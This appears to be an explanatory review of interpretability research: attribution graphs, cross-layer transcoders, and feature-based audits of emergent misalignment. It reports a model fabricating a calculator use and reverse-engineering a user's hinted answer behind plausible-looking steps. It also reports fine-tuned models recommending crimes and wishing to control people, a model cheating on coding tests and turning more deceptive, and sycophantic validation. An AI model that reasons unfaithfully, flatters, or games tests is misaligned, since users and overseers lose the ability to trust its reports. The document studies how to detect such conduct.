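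$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, as in an SAE. In the right-hand term, $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|$ is the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Including it stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty hardly grows once a feature is clearly active, and depends mostly on how many features are active.

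The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and an error of 21.7%.

### From a replacement model to a local one

The replacement model uses the CLT's estimates in place of the MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate, because a mistake at one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was not trained on such altered inputs.

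The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the CLT's error back at every layer and token position, as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights each head gives to each position, and the denominators of the normalisation steps that rescale the residual stream. Both are held at the values they had in the original model on that prompt.

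All of the local model's activations and outputs now match the original model's exactly. The local model is built to match, so this isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

### The weight of an edge

An attribution graph has nodes for input tokens, active features, errors and likely output tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between two features is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

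$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

$a_s$ is the source's activation, and the decoder vectors are what it writes at each layer before the target's. The Jacobian $J$ maps a vector written at layer $\ell$ to the vector that arrives at the target's layer and position, through the residual stream or attention heads. The target's encoder vector determines how much of the arriving vector the target reads. For two features at the same token without attention, $J$ leaves the vector unchanged, so each term is the activation times the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors, as Dunefsky and colleagues used.

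Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a feature for the word "Digital" has activation 4 and writes at layers 2 and 3. A head in layer 4 attends to "Digital" with weight 0.5 and copies information to the end of the prompt, where a target feature reads at layer 5. After the head's transformation, the two written vectors have dot products of 0.3 and 0.1 with the target's encoder. The edge weight is $4 \times 0.5 \times (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8$. If the target's other incoming edges add up to 0.7, its total input is 1.5, which JumpReLU compares with the target's threshold.

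A feature's incoming edges always add up to its input in this way, so no contribution is missing from the graph. However, some of the sum may come from error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, counting indirect routes. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, then $A^2$ contains the influence along paths of two steps, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

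$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If a "DAG" feature provides 60% of the input to an output, and "Digital" provides 50% of the input to that feature, this path adds $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to the influence of "Digital" on the output. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that suppressed the answer can rank as high as one that supported it.

By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and they affect both the graph's size and its completeness, which is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph explains. Errors and pruned nodes both count as unexplained.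 On the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the default left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser threshold left 236 nodes with a score of 0.87.

A person then groups nodes that play the same role. In the acronym example below, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but on this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough. Grouping is necessary because features are often narrower than the concepts an auditor cares about. For example, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

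### How a model completes an acronym

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with the single token "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to build the acronym. The attribution graph shows three main paths to the answer. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the first open position. Features for "Analytics" do the same for an A in the second position, and features for "Group" for a G in the third. These letter features activate others for "DA" and "DAG", which promote the output token. Features that are active inside acronyms, or after an acronym's initial N, also support the answer.

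The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the method does not trace that effect.

To test the graph, they reversed the sign of every feature in one group and measured the other groups in the original model. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA". Reversing the sign is a stronger intervention than setting features to zero, which often changes the output too little, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Even a reversal was sometimes too weak. The group for an A in the second position contains only one feature, and suppressing it clearly affected the output only at five times the normal strength.

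Editing a CLT feature can also count the same effect twice, because the feature writes at several layers. A change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change that the CLT assigns to layer 3. To avoid adding that part again, the researchers calculate the edited MLP outputs in advance up to a chosen layer, hold them fixed, and let only the later layers respond.

If an attribution graph has an edge from feature A to feature B and another from B to C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, because the same frozen weights determine both the edge and the result of the intervention. The weakening of B is therefore little evidence that the graph is right. It is more informative to check whether C and the output then change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

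They obtained such evidence for a prompt much like the one about Kobe Bryant, this time with features from every layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In its graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin", while a more direct path from Dallas to Austin runs in parallel. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found on a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the exact answer we would expect if the model first identifies the state, so the result is better evidence than an ablation that only makes "Austin" less likely.

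Arithmetic is one of the few areas where the researchers could check their feature labels, because they could run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found many mistakes; for example, they had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as kinds of harmful request, are probably even less accurate, and no comparable check exists for them.

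### How closely the graphs match the model

CLTs give shorter and more complete graphs than per-layer transcoders, which are ordinary transcoders trained one for each layer. On one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. On another prompt, it was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, so even the CLT left about two fifths of the influence unexplained.

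A complete graph could still be wrong about the original model. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on features downstream. Influence in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with these effects (1 would mean identical rankings). This is good agreement, but the figure is somewhat inflated because it includes direct effects that the procedure nearly guarantees.

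They also tested mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely the replacement model's responses to interventions match the original's. They made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer; the direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong. An auditor can therefore trust a claim about neighbouring layers more than one about a long chain. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test although they reconstruct activations better, so low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a faithful graph.

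Sometimes the graph explains almost nothing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. This is worrying for audits because people trying to evade safeguards often write unusual text. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, though sometimes a feature's inactivity is the explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. The researchers could explain certain made-up answers only by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

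Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as successes from that quarter and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Written reasoning that differs from the computation

Language models often write out intermediate steps before an answer, but these steps may not reflect the computation that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues compared the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote for three arithmetic problems with the corresponding attribution graphs.

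In one problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it calculating the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. In one of them, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they could not rule out a calculation that the CLT had missed.

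In the last problem, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which it then had to multiply by 5 to get its final answer. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 combined into a feature for 4 divided by 5, which made the model more likely to write the 8 in 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer. Its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, and the true cosine was about 0.76, close enough to 0.8 that a reader who checked it would have had little reason for suspicion.

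Two further tests support this account. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written steps consistently ended at the new suggestion, but in the square root problem a wrong suggestion did not change the final answer. An auditor could run this second test without seeing inside the model, but the graph also shows how the model got from the hint to the number.

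The researchers chose artificial problems and had a clear guess about what they would find, so the case does not show that graphs would reveal dishonest reasoning that nobody suspected. The graph also does not explain why the model attended to the user's hint. Lindsey and colleagues moved towards harder cases by tracing a model in which other researchers had planted a hidden goal.

### Explaining where attention looks

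The missing account of the hint is one example of a general weakness in attribution graphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model chose that word to copy. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the list of options, but not how it chose the option with 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

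Freezing attention can also change the result of an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words. The model started to give instructions, then began a new sentence with "However" and refused. When the researchers removed features for the start of a new sentence and kept attention frozen, the model still mostly refused, but without the "However". When they let attention respond to the same change, the model kept giving instructions. An auditor who ran only the frozen version would have concluded that these features affect only the wording of the refusal, when the refusal itself depended on them.

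Anthropic published a partial solution in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head gives to a pair of positions. The score depends on the residual stream at the position that is looking for information (the query, $x_q$) and at the position it might look at (the key, $x_k$). Writing both as sums of SAE features gives

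$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

where the matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. Each term says how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph, so an auditor can find the heads that matter for an answer and then the feature pairs that directed them.

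For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Other heads had marked "Sally" as such a name by connecting it with "Aunt". The researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the important heads used them to compute attention. The model then predicted common aunts' names instead of copying "Sally". To get this result, the researchers had to suppress the features in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensate for earlier ones that stop attending.

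In the multiple-choice question, the attention heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature. The researchers suppressed this feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one to test whether the model would switch its choice. They could not trace where the feature came from because error nodes hid its inputs.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some of its attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others do so when it does not. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appear to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

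This reply answers the objection for individual heads and prompts, but the method has drawbacks. Calculating each head's contribution requires SAEs on the residual stream at every layer in place of transcoders, so attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. A high score also does not guarantee attention, because another position may score higher. The method does not yet automatically identify which features kept a head from attending elsewhere. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable components, and finds that high attention scores arise when a query and a key align within one of them.

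### Shortcuts past real intermediate steps

The second objection is that the CLT itself can replace a computation of several steps with a single step that gives the same result, because its early features can write directly to late layers. Ameisen and colleagues found a likely example on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, then city and country features strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph replaces the long series of Copenhagen features with features at layer 1 and doesn't show the city and country features strengthening each other.

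For example, suppose a network has four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and computes "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is positive, and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is positive". Its first layer works out the two halves and its second layer combines them. The answer is yes for only four of the sixteen possible inputs. A CLT can give each of these four inputs its own first-layer feature, which writes the answer directly to the second layer's output. The reconstruction is perfect and needs no second-layer features. But an auditor who read the CLT's graph would think that the network had memorised a list, when its second layer actually combines two intermediate results.

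The training loss favours such shortcuts, and no term in it encourages the CLT to keep the steps separate. Suppose a concept has to appear in four MLP outputs, with a decoder vector of length 1 for each, and take $c \cdot a = 1$. One early feature that writes to all four has a joined decoder length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and a penalty of $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. Four separate features, one per layer, have a total penalty of $4 \times \tanh(1) \approx 3.05$.

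Per-layer transcoders also have a serious problem. If one feature in a long chain is missing from the dictionary, the trace breaks there and everything upstream is lost. In perturbation tests, per-layer transcoders were about as mechanistically faithful as CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shortcuts and rely on interventions to catch them.

Interventions are better at showing that a model used an intermediate step than that it skipped one. When a graph contains an intermediate step, as with Texas, an auditor can swap it and see whether the answer changes. When a graph contains no such step, the auditor has nothing to swap, so the graph is weak evidence that the model skipped it. An auditor who wants to claim that a model has merely memorised an answer should at least build a second graph with per-layer transcoders.

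### Tracing back from a concept instead of a token

All of these graphs end at an output token, but a model can represent information that its next token does not reveal. For example, when a prompt quotes an abusive message from a harassment report and continues with "The platform", the model may predict "removed". A graph for that token shows how the model produced that harmless continuation, but not how it recognised the abuse.

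*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for such cases, called concept-targeted attribution. The method starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. The probe's score at layer $\ell$ is $\theta^\top x_\ell$, where $\theta$ is the direction the probe has learned. This score is a linear function of the residual stream, as a feature's input is, so the probe can replace the output token at the end of the graph. The rest of the tracing stays the same.

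They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and traced each from the layer where its average score rose most steeply. For every prompt, they also built the usual graph for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The table gives two of the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity: probe score | Toxicity: next token changed | Truthfulness: probe score | Truthfulness: next token changed |
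|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the probe's score by more than half and never changed the next token. This evidence supports a weaker claim than Palit and colleagues' conclusion that representing a concept and producing an output are separable computations. Some of the separation comes from how they chose the features, since each set excludes features that are important in the other graph. The features in both graphs also had the largest effect on each probe's score, so the two computations overlap considerably. For truthfulness in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph had almost no effect on the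 score.

The method may be more useful for finding out what a probe detects. Two first-layer features explained much of the toxicity score. One was active on text insulting people's intelligence or sanity, and the other on strong swear words and slurs, so this probe relies heavily on vocabulary. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative reviews. An important feature for truthfulness responded to place names, in a dataset with false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". A developer who planned to use such a probe as a lie detector would want to know this, but couldn't learn it from the probe's accuracy alone.

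### Open tools

Anthropic has not released its software for training CLTs, but researchers elsewhere can now carry out every step on models with public weights. Circuit-tracer is an open-source library that computes and prunes attribution graphs and runs interventions. Neuronpedia, the website that Marks and colleagues used to look up features, also lets people explore attribution graphs. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) adds a library that trains CLTs, labels their features automatically and passes them to circuit-tracer. This library has its own interface, in which users can group features and intervene on a whole group.

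Training still takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a data-centre chip. They estimate about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version with 5 million features. Draye and colleagues used CLT-Forge to train a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. Compression reduced the storage needed for that run's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

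Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are higher than Anthropic's example scores, but they were measured on different models and prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence of which CLTs are better. CLT-Forge still freezes attention, so its graphs have the same gap as the original method's on prompts like the one about Aunt Sally.

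## Working back from misaligned answers to the features behind them

An attribution graph explains one output token, but a developer sometimes has to explain a change across hundreds of answers, such as when fine-tuning on one subject makes a model behave badly on many others. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI studied such a case by comparing a model's features before and after the harmful fine-tuning. In December 2025, they published a method that needs only the misaligned model, so an auditor without the earlier version can also use it.

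### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on thousands of coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on wrong car advice. When a user asked it for ten ways to make money quickly,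 its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

The researchers measured misalignment with 44 open-ended prompts. Another model graded the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that showed intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers replaced incoherent and absurd answers with new samples so that a model could not get a high score by producing nonsense.

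### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer of the base model behind GPT-4o, which had not yet had any training as a chat assistant. They expected the relevant concepts to date from that early stage. The SAE has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on each token. Testing what a feature does to the model's behaviour means sampling and grading many answers, which would be far too expensive for millions of features. They therefore used model diffing to narrow the search:

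1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 prompts, and average each feature's activation over all tokens except the system message.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features, adding its direction at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation in that layer. Keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
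4. For each of the 40, try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and choose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Keep the ten features that produce the most misalignment at their chosen strength.
5. Subtract the same ten directions in the misaligned models and measure whether their answers improve.

The researchers numbered each feature by its place in the ranking from step 2, averaged over nine misaligned models. The final ten include numbers 10, 31, 55 and 89. The other six ranked outside the top 100, the lowest at number 573. The nine features whose activation rose most did not make the list. A large rise in activation is therefore a poor guide to a feature's effect on behaviour, and much of the selection depended on the steering steps.

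### The toxic persona feature

Feature 10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those in which the user tells the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation was higher on these role-play jailbreaks than on harmless prompts 96% of the time, and higher than on other kinds of jailbreak 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

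Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When asked for its one wish, it answered that it wanted unlimited control over the lives of all people. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models almost eliminated misalignment in the one trained on insecure code, but reduced it less in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI describes steering as something of a "blunt instrument", because answers sometimes became incoherent or broke off when the steering was strong enough to produce misalignment.

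The researchers also tested why fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen this feature. They steered the original model with the feature and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every dataset of wrong answers and got worse on almost every dataset of correct ones. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a character who would give such advice. The model may also learn other things that character would do, such as recommending robbing a bank.

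The feature might also serve as an early warning. Its activation rose clearly when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. Activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero on the 44 prompts but was more deceptive in other tests. Across the models in the main experiment, the change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. However, the researchers had used many of the same models to find the feature, so this result overstates how well the feature would work on new models.

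Because an auditor may not have 44 prompts that bring out the problem, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd. Someone reading the labels of the top 100 features would probably have noticed all four without knowing about the misalignment. However, two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000, and an auditor would still need a test for the behaviour to confirm by steering that a feature matters.

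### Features that fell

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Many of those that could improve the misaligned models concern giving advice or answering questions. The feature with the largest fall, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is active on explanatory text for consumers. It is also more active than any other feature in the dictionary on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Steering with it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model and kept incoherent answers below 1%, whereas the other re-aligning features made answers less coherent.

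However, subtracting many of these features from the original model produced little misalignment. The toxic persona feature caused misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from the misaligned one. OpenAI concludes that features like the toxic persona drive the misalignment and that the assistant features protect against it. Restoring a feature can apparently correct a behaviour that losing it would not have caused, which is a reason for caution when interpreting steering experiments.

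### Ranking features with only one model

Model diffing needs a second model and ranks features by how much they changed rather than by what they do. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid both limitations. A misaligned model often gives both good and bad answers to the same prompt, so they sample one of each and calculate which features made the bad one more likely.

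Let $L = -\log P(C)$ be the model's loss on a completion $C$, which is higher when the completion is less likely. At token $t$ of the prompt, the middle layer has the activation $x_t$, and $x_t \cdot v_i$ is its component along the direction of feature $i$. Replacing this component with its average over many prompts, $\bar{x} \cdot v_i$, changes the loss by

$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L(x_t \cdot v_i \leftarrow \bar{x} \cdot v_i) - L(x_t \cdot v_i)$$

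A positive value means that the completion becomes less likely without the feature's unusual activity, so the feature was supporting it. The researchers estimate this change by attribution patching, with the average activation in place of a patch prompt. If $g_t = \nabla_{x_t} L$ is the gradient, the slope along the feature is $g_t \cdot v_i$, and the estimate is

$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx (g_t \cdot v_i)\,\big((\bar{x} - x_t) \cdot v_i\big) = -(g_t \cdot v_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot v_i\big)$$

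They calculate this estimate, $\delta_{i,t}$, for the bad completion $C$ and the good completion $C'$ and subtract. A token's activations depend only on the text before it, so $x_t$ is the same for both completions and only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t - g'_t) \cdot v_i\big)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot v_i\big)$$

The result estimates how much the feature raised the log probability of the bad completion relative to the good one. Each feature's score is the average of this estimate over the tokens of each prompt and over many pairs.

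Here is an example with made-up numbers for a single token. The bad answer suggests robbing a bank, and the good answer suggests selling an old laptop.

| Feature | Distance above average | Slope of loss, bad answer | Slope of loss, good answer | Attribution difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Revenge | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Numbered lists | 10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

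For the crime feature, the attribution is $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ for the bad answer and $-0.1 \times 4 = -0.4$ for the good one, a difference of 1.6. The feature therefore raised the odds of the bad answer over the good one to about five times what they would have been with the feature at its average ($e^{1.6} \approx 5$). The revenge feature has the steepest slope, so steering with it could easily produce the bad answer, but it was barely above its average here and contributed little. The list feature was the most active, but it favoured both answers equally.

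The score is also positive when both factors change sign. If an assistant feature is 3 below its average, and the loss on the bad answer rises by 0.2 for each unit of the feature, its attribution to that answer is $-(0.2 \times -3) = 0.6$. A helpful feature that is too weak can therefore get a high score. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also use the component along each feature's direction instead of the SAE's own activation, so a feature that is inactive in the SAE can still get a high score if its direction is close to that of an active one.

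### Two tests and one provocative feature

The researchers tested the method on a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and took the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. These features promote output tokens such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then subtracted each feature from the misaligned model, added it to the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

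Compared with the features chosen by difference in activation, more of those chosen by attribution could raise or lower misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a test with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes wrongly validated a simulated user's beliefs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing were not surprised, because attribution, unlike a difference in activation, estimates a causal effect. They expect the advantage to grow when fine-tuning covers many subjects, because more features will then change for reasons unrelated to the problem.

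One feature ranked first by attribution in both tests and had the largest steering effect of any feature on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The first figure must be in percentage points, because the unsteered model showed no misaligned behaviour. In web text, the feature is most active on heated political argument, and it promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it makes the model's answers aggressive and extreme, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

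One feature controls both hostility to people and excessive agreement with them, which is odd. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say this convergence deserves more attention. The two behaviours may share a cause, or the feature could make any answer more extreme. An extreme answer to a question about ruling the world would count as misaligned, and an extreme reply to someone's shaky belief could easily count as undesirable validation. Steering the model with this feature on ordinary prompts, where neither behaviour is at issue, would help distinguish these explanations.

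### Whether the feature caused the behaviour

As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a feature that can produce a behaviour under steering may not be what usually causes it. OpenAI's researchers chose steering strengths by how strongly they could steer the model before it became incoherent, which may be far more than fine-tuning added. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. For example, steering Google's Gemma 3 27B with a feature for harmful jailbreak characters made 62% of its answers misaligned, but the worst fine-tuned version reached only 35%.

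Subtracting the feature from the misaligned model is a better test, but it can push the feature below its original level and counteract misalignment that the feature did not cause. In Gemma 2 9B, Vetter and colleagues found that the feature that produced the most misalignment when added did not reliably reduce it when subtracted. Subtracting another feature, for megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1% in models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. So how much misalignment a feature can cause is an unreliable guide to whether it caused a particular case.

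The same replication strengthens other parts of OpenAI's account. Vetter and colleagues compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to exclude changes that any medical or legal training would cause. They picked 126 features with relevant labels from those that had changed most, and steering with 25 of them produced misalignment. As a control, they steered three of the models with random features from the same most-changed group. These produced misaligned answers at average rates of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen features, so the labels helped identify features that cause misalignment. A feature's rank by change in activation did not correlate with its steering effect, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's reason for replacing that ranking.

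No single feature seems to explain all of the misalignment. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase errors. Wang and colleagues found that no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviours. Strengthening a feature through training may not be enough to cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web documents that strongly activated 23 of the harmful features. Activation rose for 21 of them, but the training did not produce coherent misalignment. This evidence is limited because the models often began to write like web pages instead of answering, and activation may have risen too little.

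Researchers also disagree about why the harmful features rise. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) attributes this to overlapping directions. If training strengthens a feature for bad health advice, it also strengthens features that point in similar directions, and harmful features are unusually close to it. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than removing examples at random did. Steering cannot distinguish this explanation from Wang and colleagues' account of a character who gives bad advice. Wang and colleagues' test of the training loss cannot fully distinguish them either, because adding the toxic persona direction also adds a little of every direction that overlaps with it.

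*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) raises the related concern that a direction read off an already misaligned model may only describe the misalignment. It therefore extracts the directions before any misaligned model exists and tests them against random directions. OpenAI's dictionary partly meets this concern because it came from the base model, but OpenAI's researchers chose the important features after seeing the misalignment.

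Attribution is closer to what an auditor wants because it uses the model's actual activations and answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing stress that methods using the gradient alone instead find the features that could best produce an answer. But they checked their ranking by steering, which also measures what a feature could do. A more direct check would be to set each of the top 100 features to its average on the original prompts and measure how the probabilities of the good and bad answers change, which is what the formula approximates. With 35 pairs, this would take only a few thousand runs.

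### What one layer can reveal

Both methods read only one middle layer, so, as in the Kobe Bryant example, they cannot show which features influence which others. Wang and colleagues say that understanding these interactions may require circuit-level work. The top-ranked features are good places to start tracing them.

The formula also scores only the prompt's tokens. If a model starts a harmless answer and changes course halfway through, a feature that becomes active only at that point gets no score. To score later tokens, an auditor could treat the first half of the answer as part of the prompt and sample different endings. The method would still need both good and bad completions and someone who can tell them apart, so it would not work directly on a model that always gives the bad answer or one whose bad answers look just like its good ones.

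## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviours

OpenAI's researchers already had the misaligned answers when they began looking for features, but an auditor often starts with a model that seems well behaved and no idea what might be wrong with it. To test whether features help in that situation, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can compare how often auditors succeed with and without features.

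### A game with one hidden objective

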